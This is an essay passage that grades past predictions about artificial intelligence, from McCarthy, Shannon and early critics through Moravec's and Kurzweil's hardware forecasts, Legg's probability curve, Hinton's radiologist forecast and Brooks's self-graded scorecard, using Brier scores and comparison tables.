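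John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, seems to have begun as an optimist. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that this would require conceptual breakthroughs and take "five to 500 years". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots.

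The range runs from 1982 to 2477, so it is hard to prove wrong, but it still contains some information. Suppose McCarthy spread his probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that arrival in 5 to 50 years was as likely as arrival in 50 to 500. The chance of arrival within T years is then log(T/5) divided by log(100). That gives 30% by 1997, for a respectable Brier score of 0.09, and 50% by 2027. But McCarthy never gave these probabilities, and the remark may have been partly a joke. By giving such a wide range, he did convey that he no longer thought anyone could name a date.

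### Licklider and Shannon

Some well-known researchers were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a long partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Most people did use computers roughly as he described for the next sixty years, so he was right about the form the technology would take, but his dates are too loose to score.

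Claude Shannon gave more technical reasons for caution in remarks from the 1961 panel, which Muehlhauser also quotes. He argued that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which groups of parts would perform each function together and no single part would have an easily described job. He expected such a machine to be very hard to invent. Neural networks work much like the machine he described, although they run on digital computers.

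In 1963 Shannon said he did not expect "spectacular results" from simulated networks of nerve cells in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in brain science. He pointed out that the largest had a few thousand cells, and that nobody would know how to connect billions even if they had them. He was right, as research money for neural networks almost disappeared after 1969 and their greatest successes came decades later. But he also warned that prophecies about technology are usually "far too conservative", because people extend a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

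John Pierce of Bell Labs, who told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers, was slightly more sceptical than Shannon. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was based on the computers of the day. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Pierce judged the next decade better, but McCarthy was right that computers would change.

The table lists the main dated predictions. If a prediction still hasn't come true, the error is the time since its deadline.

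| Person | Claim | Stated date | Outcome date | Error in years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators are right at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | 2014 or 2024 | 14 to 24 | Late |
| Turing, 1950 | People accept talk of machines thinking | 2000 | Not yet | 26 so far | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 | Late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 | Late |
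| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics value a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed date | Unknown | Not shown by 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about them | 1967 | Not yet; weaker version from the late 1970s | 59 so far | Missed |
| Good, 1959 | Useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Arguably the 2020s | 30 or more | Late |
| Good, 1962 | Machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | Not yet | 48 so far | Missed |
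| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Not yet | 26 so far | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Not yet | 22 so far | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | His lifetime (2016) | Not yet | 10 so far | Missed, but hedged |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few compartments of intellect remain | 1992–1997 | Arguably the mid-2020s | About 30 | Late |
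| Shannon, 1963 | No spectacular results from neural networks | Until 1973–1983 | Held | 0 | Right |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Intelligent machine | 1982–2477 | Open | None | Too wide to fail yet |

### What their colleagues expected

A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, gives some idea of what less famous researchers thought. Of those surveyed, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

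Respondents who expected it by 2022 were wrong. If the shares are treated as probabilities, the group gave a 27% chance of success by 1992 and 59% by 2022, for Brier scores of 0.07 and 0.35. Most respondents therefore avoided the worst errors of the famous optimists, but a majority were still too optimistic. The shares are only a rough substitute for probabilities, because Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone asked the respondents how confident they were.

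The survey answers also cast more doubt on the *Life* article. Darrach wrote that other AI researchers thought Minsky's timetable hopeful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Two years later, only about a quarter of survey respondents expected success even within 20 years. Darrach may have talked mainly to optimists, or opinion may have shifted in between.

Researchers had seen several projects stall by 1972, so their views had plausibly shifted. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what they thought in 1960, when Simon was making his boldest claims. Some informed people, including Shannon and Pierce, doubted those claims at the time, but nobody counted how many.

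### The critics

People who doubted AI also made predictions, and a grader should judge them by the same standard. The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked the field in a 1961 book, arguing in part from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that machines could not be intelligent. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing had already answered this argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of such limits.

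Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because words don't match one to one between languages, and that computers can't have intuition. He was right about the translation programs of his time. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. But his argument was about all machines, and computers now routinely translate scientific text. He also seems to have argued that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play games.

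The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much better case in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people understand a situation by sensing what matters in it, and that programmers could not capture this sense in explicit rules. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct about 1960s AI, "for roughly the right reasons". He adds that AI researchers hardly answered it and often misrepresented it when they did, but admits he can't know how he would have judged it without hindsight.

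Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one running the rule-based programs of the time. Read that way, his prediction was excellent, because such programs never achieved general intelligence. But it failed as literally worded, because neural networks run on digital computers and do many of the things he had in mind. Simon's "any work that a man can do" raises the same problem, and a grader who reads Simon literally has to read Dreyfus literally too. Dreyfus also lost a game of chess to a program at MIT soon after pointing out how badly computers played, as Simon told Stewart.

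The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the British government's research council in a 1973 report. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. In a televised debate that year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a "mirage". The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

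Lighthill's diagnosis was sound, and more than fifty years later nobody sells a robot that can do whatever a household needs. But he wrongly expected the field to split into industrial automation and the study of the brain, with little of value in between. The most capable systems of 2026 came from work on general methods of learning. None of the three critics gave a probability or a date, so their predictions can't be given Brier scores.

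### Why the optimists were wrong

Many early researchers treated chess as a test of general intelligence. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall the belief that whoever understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". If that had been true, a chess champion would soon have led to machines that could do almost anything. Instead, programmers found a method for playing chess that had little use elsewhere. By 1994, according to Simon, the best chess computer could examine 50 million positions before a move, while grandmasters seldom considered more than 100. When Deep Blue won, Gobet writes, Simon was pleased about his prediction but disappointed that the machine relied on brute force.

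A second mistake was to assume that a method that solved a small problem would solve a large one. Simon's own account of chess shows why it often doesn't. If each position allows about 20 moves, there are about 400 sequences of two moves and 8,000 of three. Each further move multiplies the number of sequences by 20, so a computer a million times faster would let a program that checks every sequence look fewer than five moves further ahead. Rules for choosing which moves to examine reduce the number of sequences, but somebody has to find rules that work for each new kind of problem.

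Danny Hillis, who later designed very fast parallel computers, saw researchers discover this. He visited MIT's AI laboratory as a new student in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined a few years later, he recalled, the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that". A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". The mathematician Richard Bellman compared it to climbing a tree to reach the moon, because a climber can make real progress all the way to the top. Simon rejected the comparison and told Stewart that the field's long disappointment was a myth that Dreyfus had started.

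Simon blamed the failure of his chess prediction on too little work on computer chess. He had expected the excitement of the field to bring "a huge increase" in that work, but it never came. More people would probably have helped, but Deep Blue also depended on hardware that no one could have built in 1967.

The chess mistake can't explain Good's dates, because he didn't treat board games as the main difficulty. He thought the hard part was building something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't even play draughts, and that going from a human baby to a Newton would then take only a little more. He still expected success by 1978. He and Turing both knew that board games were a doubtful guide, but they underestimated how much computation the job would take, as did Minsky. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704 could match human intelligence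 "in fairly broad areas" if it only had more memory. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

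## Computing-power forecasts and claims of impossibility, 1973 to 2015

After 1973, AI researchers rarely gave dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in the collection he studied, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. In the early 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, but the excitement was mostly about products. In 1984, senior researchers held a panel to warn that inflated hopes could end in an "AI winter".

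Moravec and Waltz both estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and how fast computing was getting cheaper, then calculated the year when a machine as powerful as a brain would become affordable. If the brain performs B operations a second, a fixed budget buys C operations a second today, and that amount doubles every D years, the wait is D × log₂(B/C) years.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so a large error in the estimate moves the date only a little. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date about five years too early. But this is only the date when the hardware will be powerful enough. A forecast of human-level AI also needs a reason to think that somebody will know how to program the machine by then.

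### Moravec's calculation

As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, Moravec found the laboratory's computer far too slow even for simple vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978) estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought engineers could close a gap of that size in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". He had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but nobody funded one. AI researchers'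 computers hardly got faster until about 1990.

His best-known calculation comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. It starts with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion operations a second.
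3. The whole brain needs about 10,000 times as much, or 10 trillion operations a second.
4. In the mid-1980s a workstation costing tens of thousands of dollars managed about 1 million, so computers had to improve 10 million times, which takes about 23 doublings.
5. At 18 months each, 23 doublings take 35 years and end in about 2020. At two years each, they end in the early 2030s.

Moravec's forecast for a $10,000 computer was 2020 or 2030. The third step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he compared volumes instead, found the brain 100,000 times larger than the retina, and raised his estimate to 100 trillion operations a second. The same chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the estimate to 1 trillion. The choice of ratio therefore changes the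 estimate by a factor of 100 and the forecast date by 10 to 13 years.

His hardware forecasts were good. In his 1988 book, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that mark by 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a total cost of about $6 million. By 2019, an Apple iMac Pro costing more than $10,000 could perform 11 trillion, according to the blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019).

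Moravec's date for the intelligence itself is less clear. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2010 as his predicted year, but that was the book's date for the supercomputer. The book also predicts human equivalence in 40 years, which readers have taken to mean either the hardware or the mind. In *Rise of the Robots*, written about a decade later, he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, long after his date for the hardware.

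The predicted date also depends on whose computer matters. The economist Robin Hanson raised this with Moravec in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson observed that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a laboratory could speed up by firing most of its staff and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the biggest machine any researcher can use, the price of a personal computer is irrelevant. *Mind Children* gave dates 20 years apart for supercomputers and personal computers.

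Moravec thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of real people were available. He was wrong about the spending, since AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model. But in the same chapter he correctly predicted that large computers would do the training under human supervision and that developers would copy the results into many smaller machines.

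The method also leaves out the computation needed for learning. A computer fast enough to run a mind may still be far too slow to produce one by training. A machine running at 100 trillion operations a second for 30 years would perform about 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about three times as many.

### Waltz, Vinge and Kurzweil

David Waltz was more careful about this gap. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (1988), he estimated that $20 million would buy five Connection Machines, computers with up to 65,536 processors each, and that these would fall short of the brain's processing power by a factor of four million. If computers became a thousand times faster every decade, as an American defence programme intended, the same money would buy a brain's processing power by 2012.

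Memory would take longer. Waltz put the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost $20 trillion at the time. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, so a millionfold fall to $20 million would take 30 years, until 2017. He expected human-level AI later than that, because the software would take until "well beyond 2017" and a finished machine might then need 20 years to mature, as a person does.

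His forecast of processing power failed. Titan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2012, handled about a sixtieth of the bits per second he required and cost several times his budget. He also thought it "very unlikely" that a whole mind could organize itself by learning from a large, randomly connected network. Today's language models start with random connection strengths and acquire most of their knowledge through training, though engineers design the network's structure.

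Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied on the hardware trend. In a 1993 essay he predicted that within 30 years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. No such intelligence existed in 2023. The hardware might already have been sufficient by then, but if that alone counts as the "means", the 30-year prediction is almost impossible to test. His outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

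Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist rather than an eminent scientist, but few forecasters have had as many predictions graded. He believes that measures of information technology, such as the computing power a dollar buys, grow exponentially even through wars and recessions. In the 1980s he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.

His forecasts of when computers would match the brain were less successful. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, from about 1992, he argued that chips double both their number of components and their speed every 18 months, making a neural computer four times as powerful, and that a personal computer would therefore match the brain in 2012. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he gave 2019 for the same computing power, so he placed it 20 years away both times. The iMac Pro of 2019 fell short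 of that power by a factor of about 1,800, or 16 to 22 years of ordinary progress.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | Met by about 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | About 2030 | Open |
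| Waltz, 1988 | About 2 × 10¹⁸, at 32 bits each | $20 million computer | 2012 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, about 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Personal computer | 2012 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Computer costing about $6,000 | 2019 | Missed |

The estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of about 200,000. Judged against the same iMac Pro, Moravec's 1988 forecast therefore succeeds and Kurzweil's fails, mainly because Moravec assumed a much less powerful brain. Nobody has established which estimate is right.

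### Grading Kurzweil

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale, rating the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them and false or weakly false in 46%. A second group, on a volunteering website, was harsher. Graders were instructed to allow Kurzweil two extra years, not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, and not to penalize trivial ones.

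Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 graders. Only about a quarter of the assessments were favourable. Everyone who graded it rejected the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes. The statement they judged most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

Kurzweil graded himself much more generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil 2010), he counted 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", or 86% in total. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported an earlier self-assessment in which he counted 102 successes out of 108.

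| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Website volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

Much of the gap comes from interpretation. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people wore iPods on their blouses and carried phones in their pockets. He also counted as essentially correct some predictions that were still a few years from coming true, because the book gave dates by decade.

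If Kurzweil was 80% sure of each prediction, his own grades of his predictions for 2009 give him an average Brier score of 0.12. The nine volunteers' grades, leaving out the statements they couldn't decide, give 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% every time. That comparison is rough, because many of the statements were much less likely than a coin flip to come true and some were close to certain. Armstrong thought getting even 30% right was much better than chance, but nobody has shown what chance would be. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts.

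Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, from Wikipedia, and found 7% accurate. In *Futurist predictions*, he argues that Kurzweil fitted curves without asking what produced the trends. Semiconductor engineers already expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the old gains in speed. Kurzweil also rounded figures in his own favour. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year, but the American figure was about 0.2 years.

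### Legg's probability curve

In 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, published a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive. He left it unchanged on his blog at the end of 2011. The curve was log-normal, with a quick rise and a long tail, and it had its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Legg assumed that no disaster, such as a nuclear war, would happen first.

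The peak and the mean determine the rest of the curve once it has a starting point. If the curve starts in 2009, the peak comes 16 years later and the mean 19 years later. For a log-normal curve, the ratio of mean to peak is exp(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.34. The curve then gives about a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 and 63% by the end of 2028.

Legg later summarized his view as a 50% chance by 2028. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that he repeated this figure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and he gave it again in late 2025. His original forecast had given a two-fifths chance of human-level AI by then, and it had not arrived. Given that, the forecast implied about a one-in-three chance by the end of 2028, so by repeating 50% he had either become more optimistic or lowered his standard for human-level AI.

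He may have done both. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his 2025 forecast is for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. An expert panel surveyed in 2026 put AGI at 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

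In December 2026 Legg's forecast is still open. AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but still make mistakes in ordinary office work, so graders could reasonably disagree about whether "minimal AGI" has arrived. If they decide that it hasn't by the end of the year, the original curve implies about a one-in-four chance that it will arrive in the next two years. His date already looks better than it did in January 2011, when the median participant at a conference on machine intelligence gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Recent progress has also beaten most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

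Legg made a second forecast in 2011 that can already be graded. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate programs had these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm, appeared in 2022 and did not process sound, so the forecast was at least two years early.

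### Claims about what computers could never do

Other thinkers of the period based their predictions on the nature of the mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted this in 1997. Like the optimists of the 1950s, Hofstadter assumed that champion-level chess required general intelligence, but he concluded that champion chess programs were far off, not that general intelligence was near. He has since changed his mind about AI. Because he offered the prediction as speculation, 70% is a fair estimate of his confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.49.

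The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical understanding is not a computation. His argument, like Taube's, relies on Gödel's theorem. A mathematician who understands a consistent theorem-proving program can see the truth of a statement that the program can't prove, so the mathematician must be doing something the program can't. But this requires the mathematician to know that the program is consistent, and nobody knows that about a program as complicated as a human mind would be.

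Penrose holds that no computer can even simulate the brain processes behind understanding, so his view has consequences for how machines behave. It suggests that they would fall short in mathematical research, and the proofs of 2026 count against that. The proofs don't refute him outright, because Gödel's theorem guarantees only that some statement lies beyond each program, and it need not be one that mathematicians care about. He gave no date or probability, so his claim has no Brier score.

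The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The replies are so good that people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of the Chinese. Searle assumed from the start that the machine's behaviour is perfect, so no conversation, exam result or proof by a machine could count against his claim, and it doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions about capability.

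Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, instead expected computers to become better than people at proving theorems within the century. In an essay published in 2000, he asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099 and sketched a conversation in which a computer helps a mathematician find a proof. After the results of 2026, he looks clearly right about the direction. It is still arguable whether computers are better across the whole subject, but his forecast has 73 years left. If he was 80% sure and mathematicians accept that computers are better, he scores 0.04. He based his forecast on how mathematicians find proofs and needed no estimate of the brain's power.

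### How much credit a good date deserves

The people who extrapolated from hardware trends predicted better than those who argued that AI had limits. Their dates varied widely, but they expected growing computing power to make machines far more capable, and it did. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) argued that AI improves at the pace that researchers get faster hardware, an idea that has proved much more accurate than the paper's comparison with the retina. Hofstadter and Penrose reasoned from what intelligence seemed to require, but engineers found other ways to get the same results.

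A Brier score doesn't reflect a forecaster's reasons, so a good date from a doubtful model scores as well as one from a sound model. But the reasons matter in deciding whether to trust the next forecast. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 20% chance that hardware extrapolation is a sound method, and that a sound method would find the right decade 60% of the time and an unsound one 20%. After one correct forecast, the chance that the method is sound rises to (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 43%. The correct forecast is evidence for the method, but the grader should still doubt that the method is sound.

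The grader also has to count how many dates each person gave. Moravec gave the 1980s, about 2000, 2028 and 2050 as possible dates for machines that rival people, depending on when he was writing and how much money he assumed. With four dates, one is quite likely to be nearly right. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, it also would not be an independent success for each person who named a nearby year. Legg, for example, told Patel that he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's argument that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially.

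## Predictions about jobs and products since 2016: radiology, driving and programming

In 2012 a neural network with many layers beat older programs at labelling photographs, and the method, called deep learning, soon spread through AI research. Scientists began to predict which jobs and products it would change. These predictions are easier to check than predictions of human-level AI, because hospitals advertise vacancies and taxi companies count rides. But most of them combine a forecast of what the technology will be able to do with a forecast of how widely it will be used, and these have to be graded separately.

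### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton led the team that built the 2012 network, and later won the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in physics. In 2016 he told a conference, "People should stop training radiologists now." *Is the Singularity Near?* gives the fullest transcription, in which he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" in five years because it would get far more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

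Later versions of Hinton's prediction often leave out the ten years or make the claim stronger. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes him as predicting that AI would do everything radiologists can do. Hinton has overstated it too. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalled predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This is a bolder prediction than the one he made, because people may still do a task that a machine does better.

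In the same interview, Hinton said he hadn't thought of the remark as public, because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". But he also made it publicly at a conference. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, links to a video of Hinton on stage with two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton may have confused the two occasions. According to the transcription, he told the conference that he had already said the same thing at a hospital, where it "didn't go down too well".

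Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic part of radiology, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on hospitals, patients and the law, which he knew much less about.

The capability claim was due in 2021, or in 2026 if the grader allows the full ten years, and it was wrong in 2021. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a 2022 study, gave an AI program ten mock versions of one part of the British qualifying exam, in which candidates read 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and must get 27 right. Even when the researchers left out the images the program could not interpret, it passed only two of the ten, while the average radiologist passed four.

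The evidence available by 2026 comes closer to supporting the prediction about radiology. A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared breast-cancer screening by radiologists using AI with screening by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial is good evidence that AI can do much of a second reader's work, but it can't show that AI alone beats a radiologist, because radiologists read the scans in both groups.

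AI has done less well when it works alone on difficult cases. Researchers at Ashoka University in India built a test called Radiology's Last Exam. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of its cases correctly and the best general-purpose model about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In a new version in mid-2026, test-takers also rated their confidence in each answer. A confident correct answer earned full marks, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists. Developers have released stronger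 models since, so the gap may now be smaller.

The ten-year claim therefore looks right for some kinds of scan and slightly too early for radiology as a whole. "Completely obvious" suggests near certainty, but Hinton immediately allowed for another five years, so 70% to 90% seems a fair estimate of his confidence for 2021, and 90% to 99% for 2026. He scores between 0.49 and 0.81 on the five-year claim. On the ten-year claim, he scores between 0.81 and 0.98 if AI must be better across the whole field, and 0.01 or less if a few important tasks are enough. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a harder test before the deadline, which was whether deep learning could replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from legal requirements. AI fails that test, but Hinton's claim didn't require complete replacement.

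### What happened to the radiologists

The advice turned out much worse than the capability claim. American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that there is still "a huge shortage". The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

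Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area alongside Hinton's advice. That shortage does not count against Hinton, because technologists operate the scanners and his advice was about the doctors who read the images.

Stopping the training of radiologists would have been hard to undo. After medical school, American radiologists do a preliminary year, four years of residency and usually one or two years in a subspecialty, according to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic (2024). If programmes had stopped admitting residents in 2017, six classes would now be missing, or roughly 6,000 radiologists if each class had about 1,000. Hospitals ignored the advice, but the resident knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. The profession is now debating how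 to change the training. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026 he gave Big Technology two further reasons for his error: demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when AI makes them cheaper to read, and he had known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Hinton called his prediction "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

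Hinton deserves credit for admitting the error, but neither reason fits the evidence well. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages two small studies of how radiologists spend their day. The radiologists spent 67% of their time performing and interpreting scans and 0.2% talking to patients, so Hinton's former student may not have been unusual. Mousa puts diagnosis at only about a third of the job, which would support Hinton's explanation, but the rest is mostly supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors.

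Elastic demand can explain the past decade only if AI made scans much cheaper to read. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, finds that current detection and triage tools save hardly any time. In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), he said they can even slow radiologists down because somebody has to check each false alarm. Doctors must have ordered more scans mainly for other reasons. A simpler explanation for Hinton's error is that AI took longer than he expected to become good at reading every kind of scan.

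Hinton's new dates vary too. The New Republic reports that in 2023 he expected AI to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would extend his five-year prediction to fifteen years and move the date to 2031.

### Brooks grades himself

Rodney Brooks published his dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) introduced a colour scheme, with green for predictions that were right, red for those that were too pessimistic and blue for those that were too optimistic. He also proposed a paler blue for "not before" predictions that had come out green but remained unfulfilled years later, which would show that the date, though correct, was a poor estimate. In January 2025 he added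 a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a technology seems to have arrived but, in his view, falls short of what its makers promised.

Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the list had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In his mid-2026 review he graded seven more predictions ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open. The table checks six of the original predictions.

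| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis serve fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2022 | Not yet, because remote staff help the cars | Wrong if the grader allows remote help and counts Phoenix's suburbs, where Waymo opened to the public in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right | Very likely right; Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
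| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Right | Right; the share was under 10% in 2025 |
| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | Right | Right |
| People can buy a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably right; ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations by April 2025 |
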